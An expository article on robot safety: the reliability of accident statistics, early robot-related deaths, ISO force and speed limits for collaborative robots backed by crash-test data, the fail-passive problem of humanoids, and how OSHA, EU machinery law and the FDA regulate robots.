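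Sanderson and colleagues cite the 18 Japanese accidents as evidence that unauthorised entry was an important factor, but it accounts for only two of them in the original table. Eleven are listed under erroneous robot movements or faults in other machines, mostly during programming or manual control. Jones warned that these categories overlap. A robot can move wrongly while an unauthorised person is beside it, and the researcher must then choose one cause. A larger Japanese study of 350 incidents attributed 81.6 percent of accidents to equipment problems and 18.4 percent to operator error.

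Accident rates were unreliable partly because countries disagreed about what a robot was. The Japanese researcher behind several of these figures put the number of robots in Japan at about 150,000, while the British Robot Association accepted 65,000. Using the smaller total would more than double the accident rate.

### Which death came first

Even deaths could be missing from the records. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a bulletin from NIOSH's parent agency, CDC, called the 1984 case the first documented robot-related death in the United States, based on the information NIOSH had. A later NIOSH study, Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), gives an earlier case, from 1979. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* identifies that victim as Robert Williams, a Ford plant worker, and treats his death as the first anywhere.

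NIOSH had evidently not heard of the death at the Ford plant, which was also in Michigan and happened five years before the one it was investigating. The Economist called Urada the first recorded victim, although he died two years after Williams. The Japanese Labour Ministry's list includes a death from 1978, which is earlier than all three. Since safety agencies could miss deaths, they could certainly also miss lesser injuries such as broken fingers.

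### Later counts

The Economist reported 77 robot accidents in Britain in 2005 and credited the count to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. Guinness World Records repeats the figure. It is hard to trace to any publication by the regulator, and neither account explains how serious the accidents were or which machines counted as robots. The count alone is not enough to judge how well British factories guarded their robots.

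American deaths are better documented. Layne found 41 from 1992 to 2017 by searching the descriptions in the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading the matching cases to confirm that a robot was involved. Thirty-four deaths involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions specified the work, and in 12 the victim was responding to a problem by clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

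Layne thought 41 was probably too low because some descriptions may have contained none of the search words. Other totals differ widely. The trade magazine EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, while the consultancy Accenture cites 27 deaths in OSHA's records from 1984 to 2017. Layne's total is the most useful of these because the paper describes the search and the rules for including a case.

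There were 19 deaths in the first thirteen years and 22 in the next thirteen. Yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 over nearly the same period, so the risk per robot may well have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of the number of robots in American factories. The share of descriptions mentioning maintenance rose from 42 to 73 percent, which could be because the descriptions became more detailed, particularly after 2011.

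*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined mostly nonfatal injuries, using the severe injury reports that American employers have to file with OSHA. The researchers found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them and mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The researchers called for guards that can detect a single limb, since a system that detects only a whole person will not prevent finger injuries.

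Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, studied far more cases, using 1,076 claims to the state insurance system for injured workers. About 85 percent involved only medical treatment or no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades, and claims for longer absences fell by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues thought newer safety standards might have contributed. This is plausible, but they did not have reliable employee numbers for all the companies, so they could not calculate injury rates. A shrinking factory workforce or a general fall in workplace injuries would also have reduced claims.

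The Ohio figures also show why claim counts alone cannot measure the effect of a cage without the share of robots that were caged. The robot was in a cage in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, while the description left this unclear in 590. If three quarters of Ohio's robots were in cages, then going by the clear cases, the uncaged robots caused nearly seven times as many claims per robot. If only a quarter were in cages, the caged robots had the higher rate, by about a third.

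German data come closer to a proper rate. *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, a blog post by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, combines figures from German accident insurers with estimates of the number of robots in use. In 2020, about one accident per 2,300 robots caused at least three days' absence from work, and the rate had improved by an average of 6 to 7 percent a year since 2013. In 2018, robots were involved in 169 of the 35,732 accidents of this severity with stationary machinery.

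The German rate is far lower than Sweden's one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the Swedish figure came from a small union survey, and 2020 was a year of pandemic shutdowns. A rate per robot also falls when one worker looks after twenty robots instead of two, even if that worker is in as much danger as before.

Counts of robot injuries leave out the accidents that robots prevent by taking over dangerous jobs. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* summarises a study of American and German data that found that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. If that is right, a factory can become safer overall while its robots injure more people, so a fall in total injuries does not show that the robots' guards are good.

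### The victim's behaviour or the layout

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor in the 1984 death "may have been the victim's behavior". The operator's training had covered the danger, and co-workers had seen him inside the robot's work area before and warned him. Sanderson and colleagues also speculated that workers with less to do might become bored or come to think of a robot as a teammate; the operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby".

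Other official accounts gave more weight to the layout. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert to employers, called the death preventable and put its recommendations on design before those on training and supervision. The CDC bulletin listed the operator's apparent overconfidence, but also the rail, which was unlikely to stop deliberate entry, and the pole, whose danger none of the workers seemed to have recognised. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors, describes the same kind of accident and lists only two possible causes, inadequate guarding and a badly placed pole, without mentioning the worker's conduct.

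The operator's behaviour explains why he was inside, but not why he could walk in without stopping the robot or why it kept pressing on him. Warnings had already failed to change his habits. A fence across the gaps was more promising, and the company was able to install one after his death.

The emphasis on behaviour still has some merit. Urada climbed over a fence, and Sanderson and colleagues warned that barriers would not solve everything. They reported that some European countries were using fewer guards to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline, but they gave no injury figures to show that this worked.

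How an accident is described can also decide who gets the blame. The 1978 death on the Japanese Labour Ministry's list appears to be one of the four that Sanderson and colleagues discuss. They write that the man had climbed across a conveyor to reach a faulty part when the robot crushed him, which suggests recklessness. The ministry doesn't mention climbing. It says a limit switch on the robot tripped while he was reaching for the part with both hands, which suggests that the switch was badly placed.

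The same disagreement continued in later cases. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents to robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. The study, as quoted by the industrial supplier MSC Direct, linked most cases to workers' "irresponsible approaches" or to the robot starting suddenly. A sudden start may not be the worker's fault.

In 2015 a robot killed a 22-year-old technician at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. According to ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really*, the company believed the cause was human error because he was inside the robot's cage. But EHS Daily Advisor reports that he was there to install the robot. Installers normally have to work within reach of the machine, so his presence in the cage does not by itself show that he made a mistake.

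Some machines restarted because somebody had fixed the problem that stopped them. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe the death of a warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015 in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe he removed a piece of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop, which the manufacturer required, and the forks came down on him. This was arguably his error, but the designers had made the forklift restart automatically once the obstruction was gone. OSHA's manual describes a similar accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor, the sensor began to work again, and the robot resumed its program and hit him.

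NIOSH's 1984 alert recommended instruments that let people diagnose faults from outside the robot's reach. If someone had to go in, it recommended having a second person present who could switch the robot off. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a temporary worker at a car-parts plant in Alabama, went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot started unexpectedly and crushed her. Three co-workers were with her, but they had gone into the station too.

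## Limits on force and speed for robots working beside people

In collaborative operation, a robot and a person work in the same space at the same time with no fence between them. The factory then needs to know how hard the robot can safely hit someone, which it does not need to know if its robots stay behind fences. Between 2006 and 2016, the official limits changed from three numbers for the whole body to a table of limits for each part of it.

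DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists four ways of working without a fence:

- In hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly.
- With a safety-related stop, the robot halts when someone enters the shared space and stays still until they leave.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before it can reach them.
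- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

Speed and separation monitoring works much like the light curtain of a factory cell, except that the boundary moves. Power and force limiting was a bigger change because it allowed for collisions, so somebody had to decide how much force a person could take.

### The limits of 2006

ISO 10218-1, the international standard for makers of industrial robots, set conditions for collaborative operation in its first edition in 2006. According to Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, a robot always had to meet one of these three:

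- The tool, or the flange that holds it, moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second.
- The robot's maximum dynamic power is 80 watts.
- Its maximum static force is 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms.

The speed limit is the same as the older one for programming a robot inside its fence, and the committee may have carried it over. The origin of the other two numbers is harder to trace. Haddadin and colleagues compared the limits with injury data and concluded that they were not based on biomechanics, the study of what loads the body can bear. They thought the standard was meant to keep robots slow enough for people to get out of the way, and to keep forces very low when they couldn't.

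The three conditions were also far from equivalent. A two-tonne arm moving at 0.2 metres per second met the first, the speed limit, even if it could crush someone against a wall with much more than 150 newtons. An arm pushing with 150 newtons does not reach 80 watts until it moves at about 0.53 metres per second, about twice the speed limit.

### The crash tests

Haddadin and colleagues worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had developed a lightweight arm for use beside people and passed the technology to the robot manufacturer KUKA. They therefore had a professional interest in higher limits, but they also had measurements, which the standard lacked.

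In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) tested a robot arm at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German motorists' club. The arm weighed 14 kilograms and had a reach of 1.1 metres. It struck a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, while instruments recorded the loads on the dummy's head, neck and chest. These first tests covered only unexpected frontal blows and excluded sharp edges.

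The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which car safety engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head. They take the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over the worst interval of up to 36 milliseconds, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply it by the length of the interval in seconds. A HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a serious injury, and a HIC of 1,000 to a 20 percent chance. A serious injury is one graded 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 6 (fatal). All the readings from the lightweight arm were in the lowest quarter of the best band in Europe's car safety ratings.

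The team then tested three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests were expensive, so it used a simplified dummy head. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15 percent. The largest robot reached a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value of 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7, corresponding to chances of 1.2 and 3.6 percent.

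A two-tonne robot is hardly more dangerous to the head than one a tenth of its weight. The head is light and free to move, so a heavy robot pushes it up to speed without slowing down much itself, and extra mass makes little difference. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a robot with an effective mass (the part of its mass that takes part in the collision) of 17 kilograms already produces 90 percent of the greatest possible force. They compared being hit by an infinitely heavy robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at that speed, which is unpleasant but rarely fatal.

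The researchers also let the lightweight arm hit a volunteer, at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. The volunteer was not injured. A test on one person is weak evidence for a general limit, although the result agreed with the dummy tests.

Collision detection did not reduce the measured severity of hard blows to the head, which are over within about 10 milliseconds, before the motors can take the energy out of the arm. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found in *Collision Detection and Reaction* that it did reduce the forces on the neck, chest and arm, where the load builds up more slowly. To protect the head, designers had to limit the robot's speed or effective mass in advance, or pad the robot.

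### When the person cannot move away

The results were very different for someone trapped against a wall or a machine. The team used its measurements from the four robots to simulate this case at 2 metres per second, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact.

| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Force on a clamped upper jaw | Compression of a clamped chest | Chest injury grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
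| 14 kg | About 4 kg | 1,200 N | 14 mm | 0 |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm | 0 |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm | 2 |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23,600 N | 228 mm | 6 |

The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons, so all four robots would have broken it. When the person was trapped, the robot's mass mattered a great deal, because the body had to absorb the robot's energy instead of moving away with it. The largest robot would have killed the person. The lightweight arm stayed just below the breaking force at 1 metre per second.

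Even a slow, light arm could be dangerous when it was almost straight, because it could then exert a very large force with little effort from its joints, as a person's nearly straight leg can when pushing against a wall. Without collision detection, a rigid arm could break a clamped jaw if it made contact within the last 27 centimetres before it was fully stretched. Detection cut this distance to about 2 centimetres, because the force rose slowly enough for the robot to react.

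Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American car workers' union in which most injuries from factory robots involved a trapped body part, as in the Michigan die-casting death. The reassuring part of the DLR results therefore applied to the less common kind of accident, in which the person is not clamped.

### The argument over the limits

In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger called the 2006 requirements "quite restrictive, too undifferentiated". A robot limited to 0.25 metres per second takes four seconds to move a part one metre, and few factories would buy one that slow. The criticism that the requirements were undifferentiated was stronger, because the same three limits applied to a padded 14-kilogram arm and a bare steel one, and to blows to the thigh and the face.

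Haddadin and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the limits on both force and speed were too cautious by more than a factor of ten. Their own figures do not support this for the face. They calculated that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, only two to four times the speed limit, and the jaw's breaking force is only about four times the force limit of 150 newtons. These calculations were deliberately pessimistic, as calculations behind a safety limit ought to be. The forehead is much stronger and can withstand an impact at roughly 2 metres per second.

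The team acknowledged that HIC was also the wrong measure for most accidents with robots. Car engineers use it to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones, and it does not measure pain or injuries such as a broken cheekbone. A low HIC would hardly justify using a robot that bruised its operator every day.

The 2006 limits looked too lax for robots holding sharp tools. Haddadin and colleagues quoted forensic research in which a knife penetrated bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons and three layers of clothing at 173.2 newtons. A robot holding a knife could therefore stab someone wearing a T-shirt while keeping to the 150-newton limit. The researchers said tools might need lower limits than the standard set.

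Parts of the evaluation also assumed an average man, and the team warned that its data on bone strength did not apply to children or the elderly. It left injuries from being knocked over for later study. These omissions mattered more in homes, where much of the interest in lightweight arms lay, than in factories. Several of the DLR papers begin with Isaac Asimov's view that safety comes first when robots are close to people, but the tests supported only the narrower claim that a blunt blow from a robot at walking pace is unlikely to kill an adult who is free to move.

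### A limit for each part of the body

In its 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, ISO largely accepted the criticism that the limits did not distinguish between parts of the body. The specification divides the body into regions and gives each a maximum force and a maximum pressure. DGUV publishes the same values, some of which are shown here with the stiffness that testers assume for each region.

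| Region | Force if clamped | Force in a free impact | Pressure if clamped | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No increase | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | No increase | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
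| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |

Compared with the old limit of 150 newtons, the new limit was almost 50% higher for a clamped thigh but more than 50% lower for the face.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study commissioned by DGUV. The researchers pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits are the third quartile of the results. If this is the ordinary upper quartile of the subjects' thresholds, about three quarters of them began to feel pain at or below the limit. The limits therefore do not guarantee a painless collision, but they leave a reasonable margin against injury, since pain normally starts well before damage.

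For the force limits, DGUV's researchers instead reviewed 180 publications and chose values below the lowest grade of injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Force is limited separately from pressure because a broad, padded surface can load deeper tissue, or knock someone over, without much pressure at any point. The limits are doubled for free impacts because earlier studies found that people tolerate at least twice as much in a brief blow. DGUV considered this cautious enough but was preparing more research, and ISO stated in the specification that the values "are expected to evolve in future editions".

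An installer can check the limits with a measuring device that has a spring and a rubber pad in place of flesh. The device is fixed in place, the robot runs into it, and the robot fails if it exceeds either limit. The test includes the tool and the workpiece, which are often the main hazard. DGUV advised against collaborative operation with large, angular or heavy workpieces, and found that the pressure from an edge on a trapped hand or forearm usually determines how the system must be designed. It also told designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot hit anyone's head.

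Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes the robot-safety specialist Roberta Nelson Shea as saying that a force-limited robot handling a knife still needed proper guarding. The whole task had to be safe, and limiting the robot's force was only part of that.

### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't directly limit the force of a collision before it happens, but it can limit the robot's speed. ISO/TS 15066 therefore includes a formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) give the full derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

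The robot is treated as a single mass, m_R, moving at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_H. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed, and the force greatest, when both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

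μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

This energy has gone into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so at the force limit ½μv² = F²/2k. Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

The robot can therefore move faster if the body part is softer or can bear more force, or if either the robot or the body part has less mass. The specification counts the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying.

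*Safe physical HRI* (2019) applies the formula to a blow on the chest from an arm with 23.9 kilograms of moving parts and no load. The robot's effective mass is half of that, 11.95 kilograms. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is (11.95 × 40) / (11.95 + 40), or 9.2 kilograms, and √(9.2 × 25,000) is about 480. With the free-impact limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 280 / 480, or 0.58 metres per second.

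If only one square centimetre of the robot touches the chest, the pressure limit is stricter. At the breastbone it is 120 newtons per square centimetre, or 240 for a free impact, and the permitted speed falls to 0.50 metres per second. The researchers combined these limits with separation monitoring. Their robot worked at full speed until a person came within 0.73 metres, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second so that any collision would be within the limits.

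Clamping lowers the permitted speed much further. The force limit is then 140 newtons, and because the chest cannot move away, the reduced mass becomes the robot's whole effective mass of 11.95 kilograms. This gives a permitted speed of 0.26 metres per second, almost exactly the blanket limit of 2006. The old limit was therefore about right for a medium-sized arm that might trap someone, though nobody seems to have derived it this way.

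Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but does not make this change to the mass. It keeps a formula for a body that can recoil, which in the example would allow 0.29 metres per second instead of 0.26. The difference is greater for light body parts such as hands, which are also the most likely to be trapped.

The estimate of the robot's mass, half the weight of its moving parts, is also crude, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. The estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative". But Zanella and colleagues note that in some postures the estimate is too low, which makes the permitted speed unsafe.

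They also calculated that the limits would let a light commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, hit a chest at an average of about 1.5 metres per second if the person was free to move, but a face at only 0.22. If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, or whether the person is trapped, its limit has to be set for a clamped face. With the specification's cruder estimate of the robot's mass, that limit is 0.10 metres per second, less than half the speed that the DLR team had found too restrictive. Replacing the single limit with a table let robots move faster only where the designer could rule out the worst cases, for example by keeping the arm below head height and away from walls.

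### Robots in homes

ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although ISO suggested its principles could be useful elsewhere. For robots outside the factory, ISO had published a separate standard, ISO 13482, in 2014. It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots that fetch and carry, devices that physically assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people.

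This standard partly filled the gap left by factory standards, but it excluded medical and military robots, toys, flying and water-borne robots, and anything that travelled faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It therefore did not cover the da Vinci, the PackBot or Google's cars.

There was also less evidence on injury for robots in homes. The Mainz subjects were healthy adults, but a household robot may meet a toddler, whose face could be at the height of an adult's thigh. A designer therefore can't protect both people's heads by keeping the robot's arm low.

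### The 2025 editions

In 2011 ISO added a second part, ISO 10218-2, to its industrial standard, for the companies that combine robots with tools and install them. DGUV judged that the 2011 editions still did not fully describe the requirements for collaborative systems, and ISO/TS 15066 was meant to supply what was missing. ISO replaced both parts of the standard in 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the first part grew from 50 pages to 95 and the second from 72 to 223. The United States adopted the new versions that October as a new edition of R15.06, with a third part for employers.

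The new text replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which reflects Nelson Shea's argument about the knife. Zanella and colleagues explain that the older term had encouraged people to believe that some robots were safe by design, whatever they were holding. The body-part limits moved into an annex of ISO 10218-2 unchanged after nine years, although ISO had expected them to evolve. The revision also added cybersecurity, because someone who breaks into a controller could change its safety settings.

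The old speed limit has not quite disappeared. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counted as safe. This is hard to reconcile with the body-part limits, since the formula allows the Panda only 0.15 metres per second for a blow to the face when the head is free to move, and 0.10 when it is clamped.

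ISO 10218-2 is still limited to workplaces and does not cover situations in which the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025).

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency stop. Factory standards, however, rest on the assumption that stopping a robot is safe.

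In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". The researchers, from the engineering company Siemens, built a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. If the connection failed, the robot was supposed to do the same.

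The team could assess everything up to that command by the usual methods. In a Siemens reference design of the same kind, the sensing and decision stages together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 19,000 years of continuous running. Two electrical contactors then cut the power, and engineers know how often contactors fail. In the humanoid cell, the last step depended instead on balancing software running on an ordinary computer inside the robot. No one has a failure rate for that software, so Ding and colleagues did not claim that the complete system met any safety level.

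A humanoid's stop function is part of its program, unlike the separate stop circuit of a factory robot. A fenced area wide enough to contain a falling robot would still protect people outside it, but companies want humanoids largely because these robots can work in places built for people.

Existing standards do not fully cover mobile industrial robots that have to balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, noted that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Such robots were already in use when BSI wrote this. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that balance actively on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety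 standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project started in July 2025 and has a three-year timetable, so the standard should appear around the middle of 2028.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft government plan to write those standards by 2028, with safety among the subjects. Companies are unlikely to wait for them. China already had more than 400 humanoid models, and a government programme aimed for the capacity to deploy them at a scale of 10,000 units.

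Standards for robots in homes are further behind. The notes to the planned European version of ISO 25785-1, published by the German standards body DIN, give household robots as an example of non-industrial use, so the standard would not cover a humanoid in a kitchen. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather counted untrained users among the risks that existing standards do not address. ISO has a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The draft would cover service robots used by people of any age or ability.

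## Inspection, approval and permits

Public authorities, unlike the committees that wrote robot standards, could order someone to switch off a robot. Which authority had this power, and at what point, depended on the kind of robot.

| Robot | Authority | Check before use | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot, United States | Workplace safety agency (OSHA) | None | Fines and orders to fix hazards |
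| Factory robot, European Union | National machinery authorities | Manufacturer's own declaration | Withdrawal from the market |
| Surgical robot, United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Clearance before sale | Warnings and recalls |
| Driverless test car, Nevada from 2012 | State motor vehicle department | Testing licence | Loss of the licence |
| Research or commercial drone, United States | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Authorisation to fly | Fines, loss of authorisation |
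| Household robot, United States | Consumer Product Safety Commission | None | Recalls |

### Workplace inspection in the United States

OSHA regulates employers rather than products, so it could penalise a factory that exposed workers to a badly designed robot arm but could not stop a company from selling one. It never wrote a rule specifically for robots. In its 1987 guidelines, which were advisory, it told inspectors they could use the industry's own standard, R15.06, to evaluate an installation.

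In its guidelines, OSHA did not count warning lights and sirens as safeguards, and it accepted a low railing or a hanging chain only where the hazard was minimal and a proper fence was not feasible. By that standard, the rail at the Michigan die-casting plant, which anyone could walk around, was inadequate. But ignoring the guidelines was not in itself illegal.

An inspector could force a change only by finding a breach of a binding requirement. One general rule required guards on dangerous machinery. Another, from 1989, required lockout, in which workers shut off a machine's energy supply and lock it off before servicing the machine. Where no rule applied, OSHA could rely on the "general duty" in its founding statute of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In such cases, R15.06 helped to show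 that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it.

The inspector's findings could lead to a citation, with a fine and a deadline for fixing the hazard. The employer could contest the citation before an independent commission. OSHA could not shut down a machine itself. If the danger was imminent and the employer refused to act, the agency had to ask a federal court for an order.

IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* describes a case OSHA brought after an injury at a Nissan plant in July 2016. A contract worker who had just replaced a robot's motor restarted a conveyor as a technician on the floor above put his hand on the belt. The technician lost three fingers. OSHA cited Nissan for failing to train its technicians to lock out the conveyor safely, and a judge upheld the $12,675 penalty. This was about the most OSHA could then charge for one serious violation, but a small sum for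 a car manufacturer. Penalties for wilful violations were much higher. After Regina Elsea's death in Alabama the same summer, OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against the plant there and two staffing agencies.

The lack of a robot rule mattered less for maintenance, when most of the recorded American deaths happened, because the lockout rule applied to it directly. But lockout cannot protect someone who has to program a robot with its motors on, and the general guarding rule does not specify how far a light curtain must be from an arm. Lawyers quoted by IndustryWeek also said that OSHA was reluctant to accept a robot's programmable controller as a substitute for lockout, because the agency believed that software errors or radio interference could make the controller fail.

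Some safety experts considered the rules inadequate. When NIOSH opened a robotics research centre in 2017, its director, John Howard, said that "little government guidance or policy exists" on bringing robots safely into workplaces. He was speaking mainly about robots that work alongside people, and the argument was stronger for these than for robot arms kept behind fences.

The legal position has not changed, but the guidance has improved. OSHA's current web page, *Robotics*, lists no specific standard for the robotics industry and labels the consensus standards "NOT OSHA regulations". OSHA's manual for inspectors now covers collaborative and mobile robots. Inspectors are to obtain the risk assessment before they evaluate a robot, and to check whether cleaners and warehouse workers who walk past it have had basic safety training.

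### The manufacturer's declaration in Europe

European law placed duties on the manufacturer before a robot went on sale. Directive 98/37/EC applied until the end of 2009, and the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) then replaced it on much the same principles. Under the 2006 directive, the manufacturer of a complete machine has to:

1. assess its risks and identify which of the law's "essential health and safety requirements" apply;
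2. design and build the machine to meet them;
3. compile a technical file that the authorities can ask to see;
4. write instructions for the user;
5. sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The essential requirements are broad. One is that a machine must not start unexpectedly. The engineering detail is in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards, but the authorities must presume that a machine built to one meets the requirements that the standard covers.

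For most machines, nobody outside the company had to check any of this. The directive's Annex IV listed more dangerous products, including certain saws and presses. An independent body had to examine their design or the company's quality system, unless harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer had followed them. The list included devices that detect people, such as light curtains, but not industrial robots, so a light curtain could require a stricter procedure than the robot behind it.

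A robot arm sold without a tool usually counted as "partly completed machinery", because it could not yet do any particular job. It came with assembly instructions and a more limited declaration. Whoever built the finished cell was its legal manufacturer, even a factory building it for its own use. This was sensible, because the builder knew what the robot would hold and where people would stand. The ILO Encyclopaedia pointed out that the original directive of 1989 had also required the whole robot system to be safe.

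If a national authority found that a CE-marked machine could endanger people in foreseeable use, it had to withdraw the machine from the market, ban it or restrict its sale. It also had to give its reasons to the European Commission and the other member states. If the Commission agreed, it could require every member state to restrict machines that presented the same risk. OSHA had no comparable power over products. However, the European authorities first had to learn of the danger, often from an accident or a complaint.

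The CE mark on most robots meant that the manufacturer had declared the machine compliant, not that an official had tested it. The declaration still had some value because it named a responsible company, and investigators could examine the technical file. It was less reassuring for new kinds of robot that no harmonised standard covered, because the manufacturer had to interpret the broad requirements itself.

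### Clearance of surgical robots

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, examined surgical robots before sale. It cleared the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery in July 2000 under the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer must name a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it.

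The FDA first checks that the new device and the predicate have the same intended use, then compares their technology. If the new device works differently, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must supply evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

For the da Vinci the comparison was reasonable, because surgeons already used cameras and long instruments for keyhole surgery, and they still made the decisions when operating with the robot. The weakness of clearing devices by equivalence is that a manufacturer can use each model as the predicate for the next without showing that the first was better than ordinary surgery. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which had reviewed the clearance process at the FDA's request, concluded that it was not a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness and recommended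 replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot but did not license surgeons to use it. Hospitals decided who could operate with it and how much practice they needed, and surgeons could lawfully use it for operations that the FDA had not reviewed. In 2019, when surgeons had been removing cancerous prostates with the da Vinci for well over a decade, the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer.

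After clearing a device, the FDA required its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and certain safety corrections, and could inspect the manufacturer's premises. In July 2013 the agency sent Intuitive Surgical a warning letter because the company had not properly reported safety advice that it sent to customers in 2011.

### The 1995 drive across America

In 2009, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University cited medical robotics as a good example, praising its research on how robots sense the pressure of a scalpel and its methodical analysis of possible failures. They wrote that mobile roboticists, by contrast, had a "somewhat infamous history of disregarding regulations".

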